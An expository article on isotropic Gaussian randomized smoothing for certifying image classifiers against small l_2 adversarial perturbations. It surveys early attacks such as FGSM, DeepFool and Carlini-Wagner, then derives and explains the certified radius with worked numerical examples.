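# Isotropic Gaussian smoothing and its l_p-norm guarantees against small adversarial perturbations

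## Small perturbations and the five attacks that find them

Isotropic Gaussian smoothing makes a classifier provably stable against small changes to its input. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise of equal strength to every pixel of each copy, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the class that gets the most votes. A theorem gives a distance around the original image within which no change can alter the winning class. Researchers developed this guarantee in response to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered so slightly that people still read them correctly but neural networks misread them. Five algorithms for finding such alterations, published between 2013 and 2016, set the pattern for many later ones and show the kinds of alteration a guarantee has to withstand.

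A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed set. Here x is an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), with one number per pixel in a grey image and three in a colour image. The length of this list is the input's dimension d. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest step is 1/255, or one grey level. Three image datasets are common in this literature: MNIST, with handwritten digits (d = 784); CIFAR-10, with small colour pictures in ten classes (d = 3,072); and ImageNet, with photographs in a thousand classes (d = 150,528 at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels).

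Most of these classifiers are neural networks. The last layer computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and f returns the class with the highest probability. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute how fast any logit or probability changes as any pixel changes. An attacker uses these derivatives to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed, much as training uses similar derivatives to adjust the weights.

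An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ, with the same dimension as x, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x) although a person sees the same thing in both images. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses which wrong class f should output, and in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images and reported that one could be made for every sample tried on every network studied.

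The direction of δ affects accuracy much more than its size does. Szegedy and colleagues needed a root-mean-square change of about 0.058 per pixel to reduce one small MNIST network's accuracy on the training images to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors on the same network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

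### Four ways to measure a perturbation

The l_p norms are the usual measures of the size of δ. For p of 1 or more, the l_p norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, the largest entry dominates the sum, so the l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change. Researchers also group l_0, the number of nonzero entries, with these norms. It is not a true norm, because doubling a vector should double its norm but leaves this count unchanged.

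The perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) has two nonzero entries, so its l_0 size is 2. Its l_1 norm is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, its l_2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its l_∞ norm is 0.04, or about ten grey levels.

The choice of measure decides what an attacker may do. A limit on l_∞ lets every pixel move a little, with no limit on how many move. A limit on l_0 allows a handful of pixels to go from black to white. A limit on l_2 permits either, within reason: many tiny changes or a few moderate ones. Such a limit is the commonest way of writing down a threat model, the set of perturbations an attacker is assumed to be able to make. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, adopted l_0, l_2 and l_∞ because earlier work had used them, and added that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. (They also count a colour pixel once under l_0,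 however many of its three channels change, while some other authors count each channel.)

### L-BFGS: a search for the shortest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong class t, find the δ with the smallest l_2 norm such that f(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. For a deep network this is hard to solve exactly, because the inputs that f assigns to t form a region of complicated shape. They therefore replaced the condition f(x + δ) = t with a penalty:

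minimise c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ in [0, 1]

The loss is the one used in training, and it is low when the network gives class t a high probability. The attack is named after L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that follows the gradient downhill while keeping an estimate of the curvature that takes little computation to update. The box-constrained version of L-BFGS keeps the pixels in range.

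The result depends on the constant c. If c is too large, the size term dominates, δ shrinks towards zero and the class doesn't change. If c is too small, the attack succeeds but δ is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the shortest δ that works. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c, but c multiplies the size of δ in their formula, so the shortest perturbation actually comes from the largest c that still succeeds. This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so it finds an approximation.

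The approximation was good enough to make AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label as "ostrich" a variety of pictures it had classified correctly. Many of the perturbations also fooled networks with other architectures or networks trained on an entirely separate set of images, so an attacker without access to a network's weights can often build a substitute, find perturbations that fool it, and use them against the original.

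### FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, asked why such small changes suffice, and their answer led them to an attack that needs far less computation. A linear classifier computes a score w · x + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w · δ. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the most damaging choice moves every coordinate by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmd if the d weights have average absolute value m.

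The l_∞ norm of this perturbation is ε in any dimension, but its effect on the output grows in proportion to d, because many changes, each too small to notice, add up. If the weights have the same average size, a change of one grey level in every coordinate moves the score 192 times as far on a 224 by 224 colour image as on an MNIST digit.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, whose designers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train, are linear enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as linear around x and takes the most damaging step under that assumption:

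δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The loss is the loss for the correct class, so the step makes the correct answer less likely. The attack needs only one gradient computation. The attacker fixes ε beforehand, and the method doesn't look for a smaller perturbation that would also work; Carlini and Wagner remark that its designers wanted speed, not the closest adversarial example. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues brought a shallow softmax classifier to a 99.9% error rate on the MNIST test set, and a deeper maxout network to 89.4%. A quarter of the brightness range is not a small change in a photograph, but they argued that MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white and that people read the altered digits without trouble.

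Two coordinates are enough to work the method by hand. Let the score be

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.3

and let f return class A when s is positive and class B otherwise. Take x = (0.6, 0.5). Then s = 1.8 + 2.0 − 3.3 = 0.5, and the answer is A. The usual loss for class A falls as s rises, so its gradient points in the direction of (−3, −4), and the sign of that gradient is (−1, −1). FGSM with ε = 0.05 moves the input to (0.55, 0.45), where s = 0.15 and the answer is still A. With ε = 0.1 the input moves to (0.5, 0.4), s falls to −0.2, and the answer changes to B.

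Each unit of ε lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the smallest step that reaches the boundary is 0.5/7, or about 0.071. No perturbation with a smaller l_∞ norm can reach it. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

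Neural networks are only roughly linear, so one long step can fail to find an adversarial perturbation. A common refinement is to take several short steps, recomputing the gradient after each and keeping the total change within ε in every coordinate.

### DeepFool: repeated projection onto the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, returned to the question of the shortest perturbation in l_2, and approached it by geometry. For a linear classifier, the inputs with s(x) = 0 form a flat boundary: a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more. The nearest point of that boundary lies straight across from x, along the direction of w, and a formula gives the perturbation that reaches it:

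δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the example, w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖₂² = 25, so δ = −(0.5/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.1. The new point, (0.54, 0.42), has a score of exactly zero, so it lies on the boundary. DeepFool stretches the perturbation by 2% to cross it. The score becomes −0.01, and the answer is B.

A network's decision boundary is curved, so a single projection based on a linear approximation may not reach it. DeepFool therefore works iteratively. It approximates the network as linear near the current point, projects onto the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the class changes. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary. In the linear approximation, the distance to each boundary is the gap between the two class scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, and DeepFool moves to the nearest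 one. The attack is therefore untargeted. It is also greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

On one CIFAR-10 network, running on a laptop, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.18 for FGSM and more than 50 for L-BFGS. Its perturbations were slightly shorter than those of L-BFGS and about a fifth as long as those of FGSM.

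The hand-worked example also shows how much the answer depends on the norm. If an attacker may change only one coordinate, the best choice is x₂, which has the larger weight. Lowering it by 0.5/4 = 0.125 reaches the boundary. The table compares this change with the other two, each just large enough to reach the boundary.

| Perturbation | δ | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate only | (0, −0.125) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
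| DeepFool | (−0.06, −0.08) | 2 | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| FGSM | (−0.071, −0.071) | 2 | 0.143 | 0.101 | 0.071 |

The one-coordinate change is smallest in l_0 and l_1, the DeepFool change is smallest in l_2, and the FGSM change is smallest in l_∞. The differences are slight in two dimensions but can be very large in thousands of dimensions.

### JSMA: a few pixels, changed a great deal

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alters few pixels but lets each change as much as it can. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) first compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every pixel, then use it to build a saliency map for the target class. A pixel scores well if brightening it raises the target's output and lowers the combined output of all other classes. The score is the product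 of these two effects, or zero if either has the wrong sign.

Very few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack scores pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel raises the target by 5 but raises the other classes by 0.1, and a second pixel lowers the target by 0.5 and the other classes by 6. Neither pixel passes both tests alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the other classes by 5.9, so the pair qualifies. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, never changes those pixels again, recomputes the derivatives and picks another pair. It stops when the network returns the target class or when it reaches the limit on altered pixels.

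Papernot and colleagues tried this on MNIST, changing at most about 14.5% of the pixels. They paired each of 30,000 digits with each of its nine wrong classes, and 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded. The successful attempts altered 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The white specks are easy to see but did not confuse people much. Participants in an online test correctly named 90% of the digits when the changes stayed under roughly the same limit, compared with 95.3% of unaltered digits.

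### Carlini-Wagner: the search done carefully

Carlini and Wagner redesigned each part of the 2013 penalised search, and the penalty mattered most. They compared seven candidates for it. The training loss, which earlier attacks had used, performed worst, and the best candidate's results were better by a factor of three. They attribute this to the shape of the training loss, which is nearly flat around the original image and steep further away. A weight large enough to start the search is then far too large once the search is moving, and it reaches the target class without keeping the perturbation small.

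The penalty they settled on is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, or zero once the target is ahead. This gap changes at a fairly even rate between the original image and the adversarial one, so a single weight c suits the whole path. They apply c to the penalty, not to the size of δ, and use a binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. They also rewrote each pixel as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every number u, so the optimiser can vary u freely.

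That gives the l_2 attack directly. The other two versions need a detour, because neither l_0 nor l_∞ suits gradient descent.

For l_0, the attack first runs the l_2 version on all the pixels. It then finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, permanently restores it to its original value, and runs the l_2 version again on the remaining pixels. It repeats this until the l_2 version can no longer find an adversarial example. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding them.

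The l_∞ norm is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it depends only on the largest change to any coordinate. Gradient descent lowers that change, another coordinate's change becomes the largest, and the search oscillates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every coordinate by the amount its change exceeds a threshold τ, and reduce τ by a tenth each time all the changes fall below it.

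The last step rounds every pixel to a whole grey level, because image files can't store anything finer, and searches further if rounding has made the attack fail. Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, with little effect because its perturbations were coarse, but these perturbations were fine enough for it to matter. All three versions succeeded on every image tried from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the l_∞ version could produce any class the attacker wanted by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value.

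### Global and sparse perturbations

A global attack can change every pixel of the image, usually by a little, whereas a patch changes only one region, often with no limit on how much, as a sticker on a road sign does. In *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) classify L-BFGS, FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner as global attacks. They classify JSMA as local, along with patches and an attack that alters a single pixel.

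The word fits JSMA badly, because the attack can change pixels anywhere in the image. "Sparse" is a better description, since JSMA leaves some 96% of an MNIST digit untouched, and it applies equally to the l_0 version of Carlini-Wagner. (Qian and colleagues list the three Carlini-Wagner norms as l_0, l_1 and l_∞, but the second should be l_2.) The distinction does not itself affect an l_2 guarantee, which covers every perturbation below a given Euclidean length, whether it is spread over the whole image or concentrated in one corner.

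### Defensive distillation and the case for proofs

Defences appeared almost as quickly as attacks, and defensive distillation was briefly the most promising. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, start from a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to each training image. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. A second network of the same shape then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and the defender sets T back to 1 when using it. Papernot and colleagues hoped that the second network would respond more smoothly to changes in its input, leaving an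 attacker only tiny derivatives to exploit.

Papernot and colleagues attacked the networks with JSMA, allowing it to alter at most 112 features. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while the networks' ordinary accuracy barely changed.

Carlini and Wagner then ran their own attacks on distilled networks for both datasets and succeeded every time, in all three norms. The perturbations were somewhat larger than those that undistilled networks required, but nothing like what a drop to 0.45% had suggested. They also found out why the older attacks had failed. A network that learns at T = 100 compensates by making its logits about a hundred times larger. At T = 1, softmax turns logits of that size into a probability of almost exactly 1 for one class, and the remaining probabilities are so close to zero that ordinary 32-bit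 arithmetic often rounds them to zero. The gradient vanishes in the same way. L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA used in the original tests all computed their gradients through the softmax, found nothing to follow and gave up, with adversarial examples still close by. An attack that reads the logits avoids the trap. (FGSM is a puzzle. It went on failing after Carlini and Wagner corrected for the temperature, and they could not explain it.)

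Two further checks confirmed the diagnosis. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example (the correlation was −0.05). They also made adversarial examples that an undefended network misclassified by a wide margin, and tested them on a distilled network. When the margin was wide enough, all of the examples fooled the distilled network too.

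An empirical defence such as defensive distillation is supported only by the failure of the attacks people have tried on it, so that support lasts only until someone designs a better attack. The five attacks described here are now dated too, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) already noted that later countermeasures had defeated many of the methods it listed. Researchers testing defences in 2025 and 2026 mostly use projected gradient descent, which is essentially FGSM repeated in small steps from a random starting point, and AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

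Even a better attack can only bound a classifier's robustness from above. Let r be the l_2 distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to another class. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.5, then r is at most 0.5. A failed attack proves nothing about r, since a successful perturbation may lie in a direction the attack never tried. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every perturbation up to some length, including those that no known algorithm would find. A defence that comes with such a proof is called certified.

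The two bounds coincide for the linear classifier worked by hand. DeepFool reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.1, and geometry shows that no smaller perturbation does. Deep networks have no simple formula for this distance. Carlini and Wagner observed in 2016 that proofs of a lower bound were sound but substantially harder than attacks, and that every attempt until then had relied on approximations.

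## Why averaging over Gaussian noise resists a small perturbation

Smoothing makes no attempt to locate a deep network's decision boundary. It puts a second classifier in the network's place, built so that the support for each class changes gradually as the input changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define this smoothed classifier g for any base classifier f:

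g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate of the noise vector ε is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The defender chooses the noise level σ once and uses it for every input. The probability of the most likely class under this noise is p_A, and that of the runner-up is p_B. If f labels 80% of the noisy copies of a picture "cat" and 15% "dog", then p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.15, and g returns "cat", even if f labels the clean picture "dog". Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so in practice the defender estimates them from a large sample of noisy copies. The arguments below treat them as known.

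The base classifier divides the space of images into regions, one per class. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and the smoothed classifier g returns the class whose region holds the largest part of that cloud. An attacker who adds δ to x shifts the whole cloud by δ. The attacker can't tailor δ to the noise samples, because the defender draws them afterwards. Whether the attack works therefore depends on how much a small shift can change the share of the cloud in each region.

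### The length of the noise

Cohen and colleagues suggest that large random perturbations "drown out" small adversarial ones, and the l_2 norms of the two seem to support this. The noise vector has d coordinates of typical size σ, so its l_2 norm is close to σ√d. That is about 14 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25 and about 194 for an ImageNet image at σ = 0.5. An adversarial perturbation might have an l_2 norm of 1, which is enough to change a single coordinate from 0 to 1, or a thousand coordinates by about eight grey levels each.

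The comparison is misleading, because nearly all of the noise points in directions that have nothing to do with δ. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points along δ. The component of the noise along u is

u · ε = u₁ε₁ + u₂ε₂ + … + u_dε_d

The terms are independent, so their variances add up to σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²), which equals σ². The noise's component along δ is therefore normally distributed with standard deviation σ in any dimension, and the same holds for every other direction (this is what "isotropic" means). At σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 1 is four times this standard deviation. The perturbation is thus larger than the noise along δ, the only direction that matters, even though the whole noise vector is fourteen times as long as the perturbation.

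The total length of the noise means little. Suppose we pad every CIFAR-10 image to 224 by 224 pixels with a blank border, add noise to the border as well, and let f ignore the border. The length of the noise at σ = 0.25 rises from 14 to 97, but every vote and every successful attack stays the same.

The same geometry explains why ordinary classifiers tolerate random noise much better than adversarial perturbations, as Szegedy and colleagues had seen on MNIST. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a linear classifier withstands a perturbation in a random direction until its length is roughly √d times the distance to the boundary, and they extended the result to gently curved boundaries. The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. Franceschi (2018),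 in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for Gaussian noise when the classifier's weights are themselves random. If an attacker can choose the worst perturbation within a random 1% of the dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues' factor falls to 10.

A network may correctly classify images with noise of length 14 and still fail on an adversarial perturbation of length well below 1. High dimension does help when the extra coordinates carry overlapping information. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise but leaves most of the picture intact. Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at σ = 0.5 that is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels and hard to recognise at 56 by 56. A larger image therefore permits a larger σ, and the protection of g depends on σ rather than on the noise length σ√d.

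### The overlap of two clouds

A sounder argument is that if the clouds of noisy images around x and x + δ overlap heavily, f receives almost the same mixture of images from both, so the vote can't change much.

Total variation distance measures the overlap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of points: 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The two clouds differ only along δ, so the calculation needs one dimension. Both are bell curves with standard deviation σ, and their centres lie ‖δ‖ apart, where ‖δ‖ is the l_2 norm. The curves cross at the midpoint. The set that separates them best is everything on one side of the midpoint, and it gives

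total variation distance = 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below t. For ‖δ‖ = σ = 0.5 the distance is 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or 0.38.

The images that f labels "cat" form a set of points, so the share of noisy copies with that label can change by at most 0.38 under any perturbation of length 0.5, whatever f is and whichever algorithm the attacker uses. A class that starts with more than 88% of the votes therefore keeps more than half of them and still wins. This is already a proof of robustness, although a crude one, and it does not depend on the dimension.

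The base classifier's answer can jump from one class to another across an arbitrarily small distance, which is how attacks succeed. But vote shares under Gaussian noise change continuously with the input. At σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.01 moves every share by at most 1.6 percentage points.

The protection depends on the ratio of ‖δ‖ to σ. A class's share of the vote can change by at most 0.20 when ‖δ‖ is half of σ, and by at most 0.68 when ‖δ‖ is twice σ. When ‖δ‖ is more than about 1.35σ, the change could exceed one half, so this argument gives no guarantee even if the vote at x was unanimous.

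This bound is also looser than necessary. The winning class's share of the votes can fall by the full 0.38 only if its region ends at the midpoint between the clouds, in which case the share starts at 69%. A class that starts with 88% can't lose as much. Taking the starting share into account gives the exact certified radius, the l_2 distance within which g's answer provably stays the same.

### Narrow pockets of error

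*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives another common explanation, which is that noise should "average out" adversarial perturbations that are dangerous but unlikely. It illustrates this with a jagged decision boundary that becomes smooth. In this picture, the misclassified points near x lie in thin spikes or small pockets. An attacker can target one of these regions, but few noisy copies land there.

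Suppose a one-dimensional classifier f returns the correct class A everywhere except on an interval of width 0.04, where it wrongly returns B. An attacker can fool f by moving the input into that interval. Under Gaussian noise, f is most likely to return B when the input is at the interval's centre, because the Gaussian density is highest at its mean. Even there, with σ = 0.25, the probability of B is only 2Φ(0.02/0.25) − 1, or 6.4%. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A at every point, including those inside the interval.

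Cohen and colleagues construct examples in which f returns the wrong class on an interval and g still returns the other class everywhere, even though almost half of the noisy samples drawn around the interval's centre fall inside it. g does this whenever the interval is narrower than about 1.35σ, or 0.34 at σ = 0.25. The same limit applies in higher dimensions to the width of a flat slab of error, since only the noise component across the slab matters. A pocket of error inside the slab contains even fewer of the samples.

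However, averaging can also outvote a correct prediction. If x lies in a narrow region where f is right, surrounded by a region where f is wrong, g returns the wrong class. Anderson and colleagues report a related "shrinking phenomenon" from earlier work, in which class regions that are bounded or fit inside a narrow cone shrink as σ grows, and accuracy becomes uneven between classes.

Moreover, adversarial examples may not lie in pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues traced a network's logits along the direction of an FGSM step and found wide, unbroken stretches of wrong answers. They concluded that adversarial examples fill broad regions and that a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point it reaches. If so, there is often no pocket for the surrounding points to outvote, and a better model is a wide region of error that begins a short distance from x. The simplest such region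 is the far side of a flat boundary.

### A linear classifier gains nothing

For a flat boundary between two classes, smoothing has no effect at all on the answers. Cohen and colleagues prove it in a few lines. Let f return A when the score s(x) = w · x + b is positive and B when it is negative. Under noise the score becomes

s(x + ε) = s(x) + w · ε

The added term w · ε is normally distributed with mean zero, so it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The noisy score is therefore positive more than half the time exactly when s(x) is positive, so the smoothed classifier returns the same class as f at every input, for every σ.

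The two-coordinate classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM and DeepFool provides a numerical example. Its input lies 0.1 from the boundary, and the DeepFool perturbation moves it just across. The table gives the share of votes for A before and after the perturbation.

| Noise level σ | Votes for A at the original input | Votes for A after DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 49.2% |
| 0.5 | 57.9% | 49.8% |
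| 1.0 | 54.0% | 49.9% |

More noise makes the shares more stable, as the overlap argument requires, but it also brings the vote at the original input closer to a tie. The two effects cancel exactly, and a perturbation of length 0.102 changes the answers of both f and g at every noise level.

This is a problem for smoothing because Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly around their inputs. If a network were linear over the whole noise cloud, smoothing would not change its output, and every attack that worked before would still work. Any improvement must come from places where f isn't linear, or from changing f.

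### Error under noise and distance to the boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, supply the link between the two cases. Let μ be the fraction of noisy copies of x that f gets wrong. For a linear classifier with its boundary at distance D, a copy is wrong when the noise component towards the boundary exceeds D. This happens with probability Φ(−D/σ), so the error rate determines the distance:

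D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and it is negative when μ is below one half. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance D to the nearest error is about 0.23. In three dimensions the noise has a typical length of 0.17, so an error at distance 0.23 would not be surprising. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 the noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than twenty times D. Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples look surprisingly close only because people compare their distance with that length.

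A nonlinear f can have the same error rate and be much more fragile, because a thin spike of the error region could reach almost to x while adding almost nothing to μ. Averaging helps here because the certified radius is at least −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same value as for a linear f, whenever μ is below one half. Smoothing thus makes g at least as stable at x as a linear classifier with the same error rate under noise. An irregular f may therefore gain a great deal from smoothing, but a linear f gains nothing because it already has that stability.

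Ford and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance they found was close to the linear prediction. In two-dimensional slices through the space of images, an error from random noise and an error from the attack lay in the same connected region, which looked like a half-space (the set of points on one side of a plane) near the image.

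The agreement was only rough. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The linear formula predicts the nearest "miniature poodle" at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Averaging can remove close errors like this one. But if most images follow the linear prediction, averaging over a network as it stands will improve robustness only a little for most of them. A large radius then requires f to make few errors at a large σ.

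A further result from Ford and colleagues shows why the vote is useful even when f is far from perfect. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies of x lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, half of them are within 0.23 of a point that f misclassifies. No training method can make f robust around its noisy inputs beyond that distance without reducing μ. The smoothed classifier can do without that robustness as long as the wrong answers remain a minority.

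Counting a model's errors in noise uses no gradients, so hiding gradients, which made defensive distillation look strong, can't affect the result. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had hidden their gradients and later failed, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Why the base classifier must train on noisy images

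There is little reason to expect a network trained only on clean photographs to do well on noisy ones. In high dimensions, almost no noisy copies of an image lie near the original. At σ = 0.5, nearly every noisy copy of an ImageNet image is about 194 away from the original in l_2 distance. Cohen and colleagues point out that clean and noisy images therefore form two populations with virtually no overlap. The theorem still holds for a network trained only on clean images, but the prediction it guarantees to be stable may be wrong.

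The usual remedy is Gaussian data augmentation, which adds fresh noise to an image each time it comes up in training, using the same σ that g will use, and keeps the correct label. Cohen and colleagues partly justify this method by relating it to an ideal objective, the logarithm of the correct class's vote share. They can't train on that objective directly because each noisy copy is classified either correctly or incorrectly, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the result, so there is no gradient to follow. They therefore replace each vote with the softmax probability of the correct class and average over the noise. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Ordinary training on noisy images maximises the average of the logarithms, so it raises a lower bound on an approximation of the ideal objective.

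In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured how much this training matters. They smoothed networks at σ = 0.5 and recorded certified accuracy at several radii. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the percentage of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. At radius 0, it is the accuracy of g, counting an image as a failure if the procedure declines to answer.

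| Dataset | Training images for f | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | noisy | 63.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet | clean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | noisy | 56.5 | 52.7 | 45.4 | 34.6 |

Without noise training, the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier scores below the 10% expected from random guessing. Every row uses the same noise level and theorem, so the difference comes from f. Lin and colleagues had a reason to stress this contrast, since they propose an estimator meant to work without noise training. Still, their figures for noise-trained networks are within about three percentage points of those Cohen and colleagues had published for the same noise level.

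Noise training without the vote is a much weaker defence. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST as a control, again with FGSM at ε = 0.25. Their maxout network's error rate was 89.4% without any noise, 86.2% after training with random changes of exactly +0.25 or −0.25 in every pixel, and 90.4% after training with uniform noise between those limits. Training on the FGSM images themselves reduced it to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that zero-mean noise has, on average, no component along the direction of the adversarial perturbation.

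Both the FGSM perturbation and the ±0.25 noise have an l_2 norm of 0.25 × √784 = 7, but along the direction of the attack the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The attack therefore goes 28 standard deviations out, far beyond anything in the network's training data, which makes the failure look inevitable. Ford and colleagues, who looked for errors within an l_2 distance of 1 and trained with noise levels up to 0.4, found that noise training did move the nearest errors further away. Adversarial training moved them further still, but noise training did more to reduce errors on noisy inputs, and smoothing converts that error rate into a radius.

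Training doesn't eliminate those errors. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The same kind of network, trained and tested on clean images, reached 95%. A larger σ makes a given perturbation smaller relative to the noise but also obscures more of the image, so the defender has to balance the two effects when choosing σ.

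## The certified l_2 radius and its proof

By taking the starting vote shares into account, Cohen and colleagues obtained a larger radius than the overlap argument gives. If A is the most likely class at x, then g returns A at x + δ for every perturbation δ whose l_2 norm is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This R is the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, if f labels 90% of the noisy copies A and 10% B, then R is 0.641, and no perturbation with l_2 norm below R can change g's prediction.

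### Reading the formula

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of normally distributed numbers lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A, so Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the formula shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

| Votes for A (two classes) | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | R at σ = 0.5 |
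|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.253 | 0.127 |
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.421 |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.641 |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.163 |
| 99.9% | 3.090 | 1.545 |

The radius R grows faster as p_A gets closer to 1. Raising p_A from 50% to 60% adds 0.127 to R, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 0.522. R grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues point out that this is reasonable because Gaussian noise can reach every point in space, so f can return A with probability 1 only if it returns A almost everywhere.

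The theorem also holds if p_A is replaced by a lower bound and p_B by an upper bound, which gives a smaller but valid radius. Anyone who estimates the shares from a sample relies on this.

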